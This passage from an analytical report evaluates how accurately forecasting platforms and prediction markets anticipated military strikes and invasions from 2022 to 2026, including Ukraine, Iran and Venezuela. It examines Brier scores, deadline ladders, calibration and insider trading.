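The contest also shows why the winner of a single tournament may not be its best forecaster. Ryan Kupyn, who came first, said he had not tried to make each answer as accurate as possible. He thought the other contestants were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he also shifted his forecasts for inflation and share prices towards what he expected a war to cause. He expected to do much worse than average if Russia did not invade. Weighting forecasters by that year's results would have given the most weight to someone who had gambled heavily on one war.

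### The crowd and the invasion of Ukraine

Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives five of the figures in the table below. The figures for 31 January and 2 February come from Astral Codex Ten.

| Date | Chance of a Russian invasion in 2022 | Days before the invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 74 | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 37 | 0.23 |
| 31 January | 44% | 24 | 0.31 |
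| 2 February | 49% | 22 | 0.26 |
| 11 February | 45% | 13 | 0.30 |
| 12 February | 65% | 12 | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 5 | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 2 | 0.01 |

The Metaculus crowd was less sure of an invasion on 11 February than it had been in mid-January, although Metaculus described its forecast as "steadily increasing". For most of the two months before 11 February, the crowd's score was slightly worse than the 0.25 of a coin flip (lower is better). That was still much better than most specialists did. The Institute for the Study of War had called an invasion that winter "very unlikely" two days before the Metaculus crowd put the chance at 35%. Someone who relied only on the base rate of about 20% for crises that begin without violence would have scored 0.64.

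The Metaculus crowd's forecast of an invasion jumped by 20 points between 11 and 12 February, just after Jake Sullivan told Americans to leave Ukraine. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted a similar jump on other platforms that Friday. The crowd's odds on Metaculus rose by a factor of about 2.3, which implies that its members thought the American warning was roughly twice as likely if Russia was going to invade as if it was bluffing. The crowd's late success therefore depended a good deal on the US government. The crowd showed skill by believing a warning that the French and German governments doubted.

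Forecasting Newsletter (2022) quotes a Metaculus user who moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February "entirely" because of the site's estimates and discussion, eleven days before Russian forces attacked Kyiv.

But the figures in the table cover the whole of 2022. If the risk was spread evenly over the rest of the year, the 52% forecast on 18 January meant only about a 1.5% chance of an invasion in the following week. Alexander noted an argument for reading such figures as near-term forecasts. Russia could not keep so many troops at the border indefinitely, so an invasion later in the year would have required sending them home and bringing them back. That argument is reasonable, but readers had to work it out themselves.

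### Why the platforms are hard to compare

In mid-February the larger platforms put the chance of an invasion at about 48% to 60%. The play-money market Manifold was at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Alexander thought Manifold was wrong, but that the other gaps were small enough that differences in wording could explain them.

The questions differed widely in what they counted as an invasion. On INFER, a platform RAND later ran, *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021) required at least 50,000 uniformed Russian soldiers to enter Ukraine by the end of 2022. Soldiers entering the separatist-held Donbas counted, though they would not have been taking new territory. On Good Judgment Open, *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO* (Nick-Nolan, 2021) proposed a question that depended on NATO or one of its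 members accusing Russia of invading with ground troops, with a deadline seven months earlier. A careful person could have given the three questions different answers without being inconsistent.

The final figures from INFER (89%) and Good Judgment Open (100%) are no help in judging accuracy, because both probably include forecasts from people who already knew that the invasion had begun.

Clay Graubard, a forecasting analyst, told 80,000 Hours that his website combined forecasts from Metaculus, Good Judgment and Hypermind with signals from Twitter. When he charted several platforms together, the superforecasters reacted most to news, while INFER's forecast drifted upwards regardless of events. Alexander concluded that Metaculus had done well even against the superforecasters, but he could not tell how much of its lead came from the wording.

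### Eight per cent for Kyiv

On 11 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year. They put the chance of an invasion at about 45%, which implies about an 18% chance of troops reaching Kyiv if Russia invaded. Like many specialists, they apparently expected a limited war in the east. Russian soldiers were fighting in the north of Kyiv on the second day of the invasion.

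Forecasters who looked back on this miss offered several explanations. The median forecast mostly reflects people who follow a question casually and stay near the base rate. Some forecasters may have hoped for a smaller war, and others may have found it hard to believe that Putin would attempt something so costly. The best evidence of the plan was also secret, although American officials had been warning since December of an offensive on several fronts.

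The crowd then made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much Russia would capture. On the first day of the war, it put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%, and a few days later it still put it at 69%. It also gave a 71% chance that at least three of six big cities would fall by 1 June. Kyiv held, and Russia took only two of the six, Kherson and Mariupol. The American agencies had made the same mistake about the fighting, and many forecasters in the crowd relied on what those agencies and the press had said about the two armies.

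Individuals showed the same pattern. The writer Richard Hanania put the chance of an invasion at 65% on 2 February, when the Metaculus forecast was 49%, and at 95% just before it began. He said he had looked at the satellite pictures and the state of the negotiations and decided that American intelligence was probably right. He also predicted that Ukrainians would not mount an insurgency, and later admitted that he had expected far less fighting. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly predicted that conquering Ukraine would be very hard, but wrongly concluded that Putin would therefore not try.

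### Iran in June 2025

In February 2025 Metaculus' *When, in 2025, will the United States or Israel attack* (2025) had only seven forecasters. Their median date for an attack on an Iranian nuclear site was 12 December, and they gave a 45% chance that none would come that year. In a later version, with 11 forecasters, the median had moved to 1 November. Israel attacked on 13 June. Both versions put the chance of an attack before August at no more than about 25%, so the forecasts were much too late, though both groups were very small for a crowd forecast.

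The Israeli attack was less of a surprise to the 45 forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) attempt to execute a military strike* (2025), who gave a 54% chance of a strike before 1 November. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a week, so they gave no sign of expecting an attack within days.

Nine days later the United States joined the war. The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2025) was 38%, with almost four weeks left in the forecast window. The 125 forecasters had made an average of about three forecasts each over five months, so some of the forecasts behind the 38% probably predated the war.

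Other groups were closer. Sentinel's *Israel attacks Iran, US protests continue* (2025), a weekly report by a team of experienced forecasters, gave a 43% chance around 16 June that the US would strike by the end of August. It also reported that Metaculus put the chance of a strike before August at 60%. The scholars in the TRIP poll that week gave an average chance of 54% for American involvement within a year, a broader event with a longer deadline. The crowds were not clearly more accurate than the scholars.

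RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) shows a final forecast of 92% from 90 people, which is the highest figure but the least informative. The question opened on 18 June and the organisers settled it on 23 June, after the bombing, so many of those people may have already known about the strike when they made their final forecasts.

### Venezuela and the problem of timing

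Forecasters expected a US strike on Venezuela earlier than it came. At the start of November 2025, Sentinel put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52%, down from 61% a week earlier. There was no strike in November, and the US attacked openly on 3 January 2026.

In *When will the US publicly acknowledge that it executed a military strike*, sai_39 (2025) asked people on Good Judgment Open to spread their forecasts over four periods. The table compares the crowd's forecasts shortly before the first period ended with those from a month earlier.

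| Acknowledged strike on a ground target in Venezuela | A month earlier | Shortly before 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Before 8 December 2025 | 49% | 16% |
| 8 December to 8 March | 22% | 38% |
| 9 March to 7 June | 7% | 15% |
| Not before 8 June 2026 | 22% | 31% |

As weeks passed without a strike, the crowd moved most of the probability to later periods instead of deciding that the threat was a bluff. Its estimate of the chance of a strike by early June fell only from 78% to 69%. The attack came in the period it then considered most likely. Forecasters should update this way rather than repeat "any day now" or drop the subject, as some commentators do.

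Whether forecasters were right again depended on how the question defined an attack. Metaculus' *Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?*, which had 357 forecasters, resolved as "yes", although the open attack came three days into 2026. This was probably because of the CIA's strike on the dock in late December, which would not have counted on Good Judgment Open, whose rules excluded CIA operations.

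### The second attack on Iran

Around 21 February 2026, a week before the US and Israel attacked Iran, Good Judgment Open showed a 75% chance of an American strike before 26 December. Like the matching Polymarket price, this was a forecast of whether an attack would come, not when. Spread evenly over the period, it amounted to about a 3% chance of a strike each week.

Sentinel had given a much sharper forecast a month earlier, in late January. Its *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) put the chance of a US strike before April at 66%, with individual forecasts from 50% to 78%. Sentinel's members judged the build-up to be strong evidence for a strike, though they noted that the base rate for any two-month period was low and that Trump had said the force heading for Iran might not be used.

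At about that time, Good Judgment Open put the probability at 62% for a window five times as long. Spread evenly over their windows, Sentinel's forecast implied about 11% a week and Good Judgment Open's about 2%, even though the headline figures were similar.

### The strikes that did not come

Forecasting sites keep questions about events that did not happen, unlike the lists of pundits' errors. Metaculus' *Will the United States intervene militarily in Venezuela again before May 2026?* had 432 forecasters and resolved "no". In April 2024, NMorrison (2024) asked Metaculus users in *Israel Deadly Attack on Iran Before May 2024?* how likely a war between the US and Iran was before 2025. They gave it a 1% chance if Israel did not carry out a deadly attack on Iran that month. Israel did not, and no such war occurred.

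The table compares four forecasts of strikes that did not happen with six forecasts of strikes that did. The 8% figure is the last one from Good Judgment Open's question *Before 1 December 2025, will the US publicly acknowledge that it executed* (2025).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Chance | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | 13 June 2025 | Israeli strike on Iran before November | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |
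| Metaculus | About 16 June 2025 | US strike on Iran before August | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Sentinel | About 16 June 2025 | US strike on Iran by the end of August | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Good Judgment Open | 21 June 2025 | US strike on Iran before 18 July | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| Metaculus | Mid-July 2025 | New Israeli strike on Iran before September | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Good Judgment Open | Second half of 2025 | Second US strike on Iran before 23 December | 9% | No | 0.01 |
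| Sentinel | Early November 2025 | US airstrike on Venezuela before December | 52% | No | 0.27 |
| Good Judgment Open | End of November 2025 | Acknowledged US strike on Venezuela before December | 8% | No | 0.01 |
| Sentinel | Late January 2026 | US strike on Iran before April | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Good Judgment Open | About 21 February 2026 | US strike on Iran before 26 December | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |

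The crowds gave an average probability of 56% to strikes that happened and 27% to those that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.17, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. This suggests the crowds could tell riskier situations from safer ones, but not very well.

Three of the ten rows concern the same American strike in June 2025, so the table provides less evidence than ten separate cases would. The 8% was a closing figure, recorded when almost no time was left for a strike. Every question had a window longer than a week when forecasters first answered, so none tested whether a crowd can recognise an imminent attack.

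A proper test would need many more questions, and no platform seems to have published a calibration record for conflict questions alone. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reported that his company's probabilities differed from actual frequencies by less than one percentage point on average, across 1,141 markets over 12 years. That is impressive, but the figure combines markets on all subjects.

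Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose membership overlaps with Sentinel's, also has a record that covers forecasting in general rather than military strikes specifically. Its members' Brier scores on Good Judgment Open were 18% to 37% lower (better) than the typical forecaster's. The team also ranked fourth on another platform in 2022 because of one large bet on the invasion of Ukraine, but one good judgment does not show a general ability to predict wars.

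Even a platform that published such a record would need about 64 independent questions with forecasts near 20% to show that events given that probability do not really happen 30% of the time. Collecting them could take many years, because several questions often concern the same crisis.

### Crowds against analysts with secrets

The best-known claim about these crowds is that they beat professional intelligence analysts. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had reportedly done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret material. This compares the best forecasters with the average analyst, and selecting the best analysts in the same way might have closed much of the gap.

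The intelligence agencies also had their own prediction market, a classified site where staff from across the agencies could trade on the outcome of world events. Its founders wanted a quick way for members to reach a numerical consensus.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared a prediction market with intelligence agencies' analysis reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same events on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts who had not traded on those events to read each report and estimate the probability it implied. The market's probabilities were significantly more accurate than the analysts' estimates of what the reports implied.

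The readers, each working alone, also made their own forecasts. These were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after the readers had seen the reports, which weakens the case for the market. The probabilities that readers attributed to the reports also closely tracked their own opinions, so the study may not have measured what the reports meant. The reports may have contained useful information that was partly lost in their wording, a problem Kent had met in 1951.

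Everyone in the study had access to classified information, so it can't show whether a crowd without that access can match analysts who have it. Its headline results also don't show how many of the 99 events concerned attacks.

A prediction market's accuracy depends on its design as well as its members. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets where a formula always quoted a price were more accurate than markets where traders had to find someone to take the other side. A poor result from one internal market would therefore not show that internal markets don't work.

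*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence agencies add forecasting to their existing methods instead of replacing them. The Ukraine record supports that advice, since the Metaculus crowd's forecast moved decisively only after an intelligence warning.

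## What do prediction-market prices reveal before a strike?

Traders on a prediction market risk money, unlike forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, who risk only their reputations. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by betting against it, so the price should reflect much of what traders know. Newspapers now publish these prices, and an article in a US Army intelligence journal proposed using them as early indicators of security threats. Economists were already testing the idea before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

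### Betting on Saddam Hussein's fall

In September 2002 TradeSports, a betting exchange based in Ireland, opened contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a stated date. The main deadlines were the end of December 2002, March 2003 and June 2003, an early example of a deadline ladder. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, followed the prices until 6 February 2003 and estimated that the chance of war had reached 75%. The invasion began six weeks later, on 20 March.

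Prices of a contract on Saddam's removal moved closely with the "Saddameter", journalist William Saletan's regular estimate in Slate of the odds of invasion, with a correlation of 0.88. Saletan relied mainly on wire-service reports and did not know that people were betting on the war, so the market may have added little to what a careful reader of the news could work out. His estimates were also consistently higher than the prices, and therefore closer to the outcome, since the invasion happened. But the two did not measure quite the same event, because the contract could pay nothing if the war started late or went slowly.

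Bettors had traded only about $163,000 on the three contracts by early February 2003. By comparison, Polymarket users bet $425 million on geopolitical questions in the week of the 2026 attack on Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026).

The contract that paid out if Saddam lost power by the end of March 2003 expired worthless, as Amihud and Wohl (2003) report in *Political News and Stock Prices*. The war had started 11 days earlier, but Saddam was still in power, so anyone who had bought the contract as a bet on war by March lost the whole stake despite being right about the war. By 11 April the June contract had risen to 98% of its full value. Before the war, Leigh and colleagues had left the March contract out of one of their main calculations because its recent price seemed to reflect the chance of delay as well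 as the chance of war.

Three years later, bettors could trade on an attack on Iran through the exchange Intrade. Just after Seymour Hersh's 2006 article on American war plans, a contract there put the chance of an overt US or Israeli air strike at 26.8%, according to the Australian news site Crikey. The article had moved the price by less than one point. It had been as high as 42.9% the previous December. No strike came in the following year, so the traders were right not to react much to Hersh.

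### What bond prices show

Government bonds offer a much longer record. Investors who expect a country to fight a war pay less for its bonds, which raises their yield, because war makes default and inflation more likely. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used bond yields to estimate how much risk investors saw before wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war began and were surprised when it did.

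A sharp fall in prices when war breaks out does not by itself prove that investors misjudged the risk. Suppose a bond is worth 100 in peace and 80 in war, and investors correctly put the chance of war at 20%. The bond will trade at 96, then fall by 16 if war comes or rise by 4 if peace holds. The gains and losses balance over many crises, but anyone who looks only at the wars will see only the falls. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) likewise argue in *Pricing Conflict Risk* that price swings after violence do not show that markets misprice the risk of conflict.

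In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues assembled more than 300,000 monthly prices since 1822 and found that military threats lower sovereign bond prices, as wars do. But a bond price reflects both the chance of a war and its likely cost to the borrower, so it is little use for predicting a limited air raid and almost no use for predicting its date. A prediction-market contract on the strike itself avoids the first problem, because its payout doesn't depend on the cost of the war.

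### Why 90% accuracy means little

In March 2025 Polymarket advertised that its prices were about 90% accurate a month before a market closed. The figure came from the data scientist Alex McCullough, who also found 94% accuracy four hours before closing, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025). A market counted as accurate if its price was on the same side of 50% as the outcome.

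Most contracts are on events that do not happen. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the Yes/No markets settled by September 2026 had resolved No, so someone who always predicted No would have been 74% accurate. If traders in 100 markets with that split priced all 74 No markets below 50% but only 16 of the 26 Yes markets above it, they would be 90% accurate but miss 10 of the 26 events. CoinDesk reported that McCullough made a similar point to Polymarket's blog, saying that long-dated markets look accurate because they include plainly unlikely outcomes, such as Gavin Newsom winning the last presidential election, on which people had traded $54 million.

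Polymarket's average Brier score has the same weakness. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a forum post from April 2026, reported a score of 0.025 one day before markets ended. That is far better than the 0.15 to 0.20 it gave for superforecasters on geopolitical questions, but the post warned against the comparison because the superforecasters' questions were harder.

Accuracy can hide missed strikes, as one crisis shows. One week before the attack on Iran in February 2026, 25 Polymarket contracts on whether the United States would strike by a given date were still trading. Seven had deadlines before the attack and resolved No. Traders had priced all seven below 0.5, so there were no false alarms at that point. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only eight were priced above 0.5, for a recall of 44%. Those eight all had deadlines at the end of March or later, and traders had priced every contract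 with a deadline in the first weeks after the attack at 0.5 or lower.

### Timing 208 events

To measure recall, Fan and colleagues collected every trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026, about 1.24 billion trades in 2.37 million markets. Of the 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, they kept those that resolved Yes and could be settled by a single news report, such as one of a missile attack. They counted an event once even if it settled several contracts. They left out scheduled events, elections, official statements and changes of control shown on maps.

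To find out when the public learned of each event, the researchers had an AI agent search the web twice, independently, for the earliest report that met the contract's rules. A third search decided between the answers when they differed. The researchers checked the first 200 of these times by hand and dropped any event whose times still disagreed by more than six hours, which left 208 events. The first two searches agreed to within five minutes only about half the time, so the times are accurate to within hours. That is accurate enough to reproduce Polymarket's rulings for 98% of the contracts concerned.

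For each event, Fan and colleagues followed the most heavily traded contract that the event settled as Yes, and counted the event as predicted if its price was at least 0.5. One day before the first report, traders had predicted 109 of the 193 events that had a contract trading, or 56%. A week before, they had predicted 43% of the 132 events that had one. If events without a contract count as missed, traders had predicted 52% of all 208 events a day ahead and about 27% a week ahead.

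In the comparison group of 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, traders had predicted 98% a week ahead and all of them a day ahead. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) also reports a perfect record on Kalshi, a US exchange, the day before Federal Reserve decisions. Central banks publish their meeting dates and their officials usually hint at the result, whereas air raids have no published date.

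The type of event made a large difference:

| Type of event | Number of events | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 0.97 |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 0.76 |
| Military strikes | 49 | 0.32 |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 0.32 |

The table includes only events that happened, so it can show how many strikes traders expected but not whether their probabilities were too low. The 0.32 for strikes would be well calibrated if strikes followed about a third of the times when a contract stood at that price.

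The price also depended heavily on the contract's deadline. One day before the event, the median price was 0.10 for contracts with a deadline within a day after it, and 0.78 for those with a deadline at least 90 days after it. Among events that had contracts trading with at least two deadlines, the median price was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest. Traders often expected the event, but later than it happened.

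Differences in deadlines do not explain why strikes had lower prices than talks. After adjusting for the deadline, the amount of trading and the age of the contract, Fan and colleagues still found that prices were 0.37 higher for talks than for strikes. The amount of trading made no clear difference, so a busy market was not a better warning than a quiet one.

Traders had predicted 64% of events by six hours before the first report, and 78% by the last minute. This late rise came too late for anyone who needed to leave a city, and it may partly come from earlier reports that the searches missed and partly from traders who already knew about the events.

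Traders also expected some events too early. Fan and colleagues looked at 180 contracts with deadlines in the 90 days before an event, all of which resolved No. Of these, 35 closed at 0.5 or higher on at least one day, but all 35 had fallen below 0.5 by the day before their deadlines.

### Reading a ladder as one forecast

Fan and colleagues treated all the contracts in a deadline ladder, a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, as one forecast of the event's date. This let them separate whether traders expect an event from when they expect it. They found 338 ladders on geopolitical events, with 1,551 contracts in total.

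The price for the last deadline, called π, is the chance that the event happens within the ladder. Prices should never fall as the deadline gets later, because a strike that happens by February has also happened by December. When prices fall, the method adjusts them as little as possible to restore the order. Drops of more than two cents appeared on only 0.6% of the days. Between one deadline and the next, the method assumes the same risk every day.

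The forecast then receives a logarithmic score, which splits exactly into two parts:

if the event happens: log₂ P = log₂ π + log₂ g

if it does not: log₂ P = log₂ (1 − π)

Here P is the probability the ladder gave the actual outcome. If the event happens, g is the probability, conditional on its happening, that it would fall between the two neighbouring deadlines where it did. The π term scores the forecast of whether the event happens, and the g term scores the forecast of its timing.

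For example, on 21 February 2026 traders put the chance of a US strike on Iran at 0.20 by 28 February, 0.63 by 31 March and 0.75 by 31 December. With only these three prices, the strike on 28 February fell in the first interval, so P was 0.20, π was 0.75 and g was 0.27. The score for whether a strike would happen is log₂ 0.75, or −0.42, and the score for when is log₂ 0.27, or −1.91. They add up to −2.32, which is log₂ 0.20, and most of that loss came from the timing.

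Fan and colleagues compared the traders' timing score with that of a forecaster who accepts π but spreads it evenly over the remaining days. That forecaster would have given a strike in the week to 28 February a 3% chance and received a timing score of −4.62. Each additional bit means twice the probability given to what happened. The traders scored 2.7 bits higher than the even spread, so they had information about timing that week, although they still thought a strike by the 28th unlikely.

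Most days were much less informative. Over 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day), prices gave 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen, beyond a base rate taken from other conflicts, and only 0.04 bits about when. Information about whether it would happen raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 19% on average, while information about timing raised it by about 3%. Timing accounted for 13% of the total information.

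The one-eighth figure is uncertain because the ladders cover only 45 separate storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran. The researchers therefore resampled whole storylines to measure uncertainty. Prices reduced the timing penalty by 9% compared with an even spread, but the interval runs from −7% to 26%, so the true gain could be zero. Prices beat a second reference, which also accounted for how quickly such events usually happen, by 18%, with an interval from 8% to 26%.

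The timing share is small partly because the method scores timing as zero whenever the event does not happen, as on two-thirds of the ladder-days. On the other ladder-days, prices gave 0.11 bits of information about timing, which is more than the average of 0.04 across all ladder-days but still little.

Almost all the timing information came on days when π was at least 0.5. When traders thought the event unlikely, with π below 0.2, their prices predicted the date less accurately than an even spread of probability would have. The predicted dates were inaccurate even one day before the event. For 50 events with a usable ladder at that point, Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 0.5 or higher as the date traders expected. That date fell within three days of the event in 11 cases. In 8 cases no deadline reached 0.5, and in the other 42 the expected date was a median of 18 days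 too late.

### Eight weeks of prices on Iran

Polymarket listed 63 deadlines in 2026 for a US strike on Iran, and the prices show how traders changed their minds. Because prices for a fixed deadline fall as time passes, the last column of the table converts each price into a constant daily risk of a strike. The early January prices come from Interactive Brokers, the 9 February price from Israel Hayom's *What are Polymarket bettors wagering on Iran strike?*, and the rest from Fan and colleagues.

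| Date in 2026 | Strike by | Price | Days left | Implied daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 January | 31 January | 0.18 | 25 | 0.8% |
| 14 January | 31 January | 0.78 | 17 | 8.5% |
| 30 January | 28 February | About 0.6 | 29 | 3.1% |
| 9 February | 28 February | 0.23 | 19 | 1.4% |
| 21 February | 28 February | 0.20 | 7 | 3.1% |
| 27 February | 28 February | 0.07 | 2 | 3.6% |

The highest daily risk by far came on 14 January, 45 days before the attack. American tanker aircraft left Qatar that day and the columnist Tom Rogan announced that a strike was imminent, so he and the traders seem to have read the same signs in the same way. The contract for 31 January resolved No. One failure at 78% does not prove bad judgment, since such forecasts should fail about one time in five, and President Trump had reportedly come close to ordering a strike.

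The first US–Iranian talks, held in Oman on 6 February, calmed traders. By 9 February, they put the chance of a strike at 23% by the end of the month and 53% by the end of June. Over the next 12 days, the chance they gave a strike by the end of March rose from 41% to 63%, although less time remained. The chance of one by 28 February slipped from 23% to 20%. Traders had become much more confident that a strike would come in the next few weeks, but thought it only somewhat more likely on any given day.

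The 20% price on 21 February was a better warning than it looked. It was nearly seven times the weekly risk implied by spreading the year-end price evenly across weeks, and about five times the share of ladder-days on which an event followed within a week. It gave people good reason not to fly to Tehran, but anyone reassured by prices below 50% would have been taken by surprise.

Traders were about as worried on the 27th as on the 21st, and much less worried than in mid-January. The price fell to 0.07 on the day before the attack, but at an unchanged daily risk of 3.1%, a contract with two days left would have been worth 0.06. Nothing in these prices shows that traders noticed the final preparations.

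Hours before the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, traders in a related market gave a 27% chance that he would be out of office by the end of March, Abhijnan Rej wrote for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. That price had also peaked on 14 January, at 44.5%. Rej argues that intelligence agencies can use prices only when they show a clear trend early enough to act on, and that this market showed no such trend. He adds that a price doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is, since nobody can tell whether a buyer has a source or has just been reading social media. Rej is right about the evidence, but a steady 27% can still help someone judge a risk over a month, even if it doesn't help them judge the coming night.

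### One warning in four

Fan and colleagues tested how well prices warn of an event within the next seven days. An event followed within seven days on 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days. They compared the probability from the whole ladder with the price most readers look at, which is that of the single contract with the first deadline at least a week away.

When each method's threshold is set to catch half of the 494 events, the ladder has a precision of 26.5%, with about 250 of its roughly 930 warnings correct. The single contract has a precision of 21.1% and needs about 1,170 warnings to catch the same number. Both methods do far better than chance. A ladder warning multiplies the odds of an event in the coming week by about nine, compared with the fivefold increase assumed earlier for an embassy evacuation. But because the starting odds are so low, nearly three in four ladder warnings are still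 false.

Many readers simply treat a price of 0.5 or more as a warning, and the choice of method matters much more then:

| Reading of the prices | Recall | Precision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 43.5% | 24.1% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% | 0.033 |
| Always "no event" | 0% | None | 0.039 |

The single contract has a worse Brier score than a forecaster who always says no. Its deadline may fall weeks after the seven days being forecast, so its price includes the chance of a later event and is too high as a weekly forecast. The ladder doesn't have this problem, but it scores only slightly better than always saying no, and at this threshold it misses four events in five.

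The price for the last deadline gave the worst warnings, although it is often the highest and so makes the most striking headline. Fan and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on ladders from other conflicts, but it did no better than the simple reading.

Contracts that cover only a day or a week would directly show whether traders expect a strike soon. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) counted 199 conflict markets that settled daily or weekly, but their median trading volume was only $82,000.

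These figures cover geopolitical events in general. The 494 include talks and ceasefires, which traders may find easier or harder to date than strikes, so the precision for strikes alone could be well above or below one in four. The ladder-days also overlap heavily, because one attack can add seven consecutive days to the count on each of several ladders, and the evidence comes from the same 45 storylines. Attacks that nobody thought worth betting on have no ladder, so a market's recall over all attacks must be lower than its recall over the attacks it listed.

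### Are the prices calibrated?

Prices can be well calibrated even if only one warning in four is right, so calibration needs its own test.

In the study closest to this subject, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran a real-money market in 2023 and 2024 on 55 geopolitical events, including Chinese violence against Taiwan (*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*). The prices were well calibrated, but 55 events are too few to test how well a market forecasts something as rare as a strike. The researchers also consider it impressive that prediction markets gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 43% chance on 1 January 2022. The Metaculus crowd, with no money at stake, had been at 35% three weeks earlier and reached 52% by 18 January, so the markets had no obvious lead.

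Larger studies of markets on all subjects find a common distortion. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices become more accurate as a market approaches its close. The prices also show a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply, and likely ones more often. One cause may be that people like to bet that things will happen. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) found that Kalshi traders overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No.

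The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how contracts are weighted and grouped. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost 19 cents per dollar, although the margin of error includes zero. The loss shrinks to 6 cents when every contract gets equal weight, and it becomes a gain of 4 cents when related contracts are grouped by event. Strike ladders are an extreme case of related contracts. The attack on Iran settled 18 of the contracts that had been trading a week earlier, so counting them separately would count one surprise 18 times.

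Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the distortion by subject, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Sports prices were close to the true frequencies in the last days before an event, but political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges. Le corrects for this with the formula forecasters use to extremize a crowd's average, but estimates the exponent from past contracts. For Kalshi political contracts about a week before they end, the exponent is 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%.

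Applied to Iran, the correction would have made the forecasts worse. It would have raised the 14 January price from 78% to 91% on a contract that resolved No, and cut the 21 February price from 20% to 7% on one that resolved Yes. Two prices from one crisis can't refute a pattern found in millions of trades, but the pattern may not hold for strikes. Le's political category consists largely of elections and government policy, where the date is usually known and the uncertainty is about who wins. Even within politics, Le found that prices on Trump administration contracts were too close to 50% at some horizons and too extreme at others. A correction for strike prices would have to be estimated from contracts on strikes, including the many that resolved No.

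## Do traders with inside knowledge make these markets better warnings?

Soldiers and officials who know the date of an attack could in principle correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract on a strike by tonight costs 10 cents, and an officer knows that the bombers have taken off. Each share will almost certainly pay a dollar, so the officer buys. The purchases use up the cheapest offers and raise the price, so anyone watching can see that something has changed. Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, argues that such trading gives these markets an advantage over other forecasts, though he calls the betting "ethically repulsive".

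Insider trading warns the public only if an insider is willing to bet, spends enough to move the price, and does so early. But insiders have reasons to avoid moving the price and to bet late. Placing small orders from several accounts lets them buy shares more cheaply and hide their identities. Waiting until the last hours protects them if the attack is cancelled, as President Trump's was in June 2019.

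Outsiders also have to distinguish informed purchases from ordinary ones. Suppose suspicious buying appears on the evening before half of all strikes and on one in twenty other evenings. If the risk of a strike is 3% a day, roughly what Polymarket prices implied in late February 2026, a strike would follow suspicious buying only about a quarter of the time. A trader who could still buy at 17 cents would profit on average by following these signals, but a family in Tehran would face about three false alarms for every real one, with only hours to leave each time.

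### The bets on 28 February

In the hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, six new Polymarket accounts bought shares that would pay out if a strike happened by 28 February, some for as little as 10 cents. Together they made about $1.2 million, according to *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026). One account, "Magamyman", placed its first trade 71 minutes before news of the attack broke and made about $553,000.

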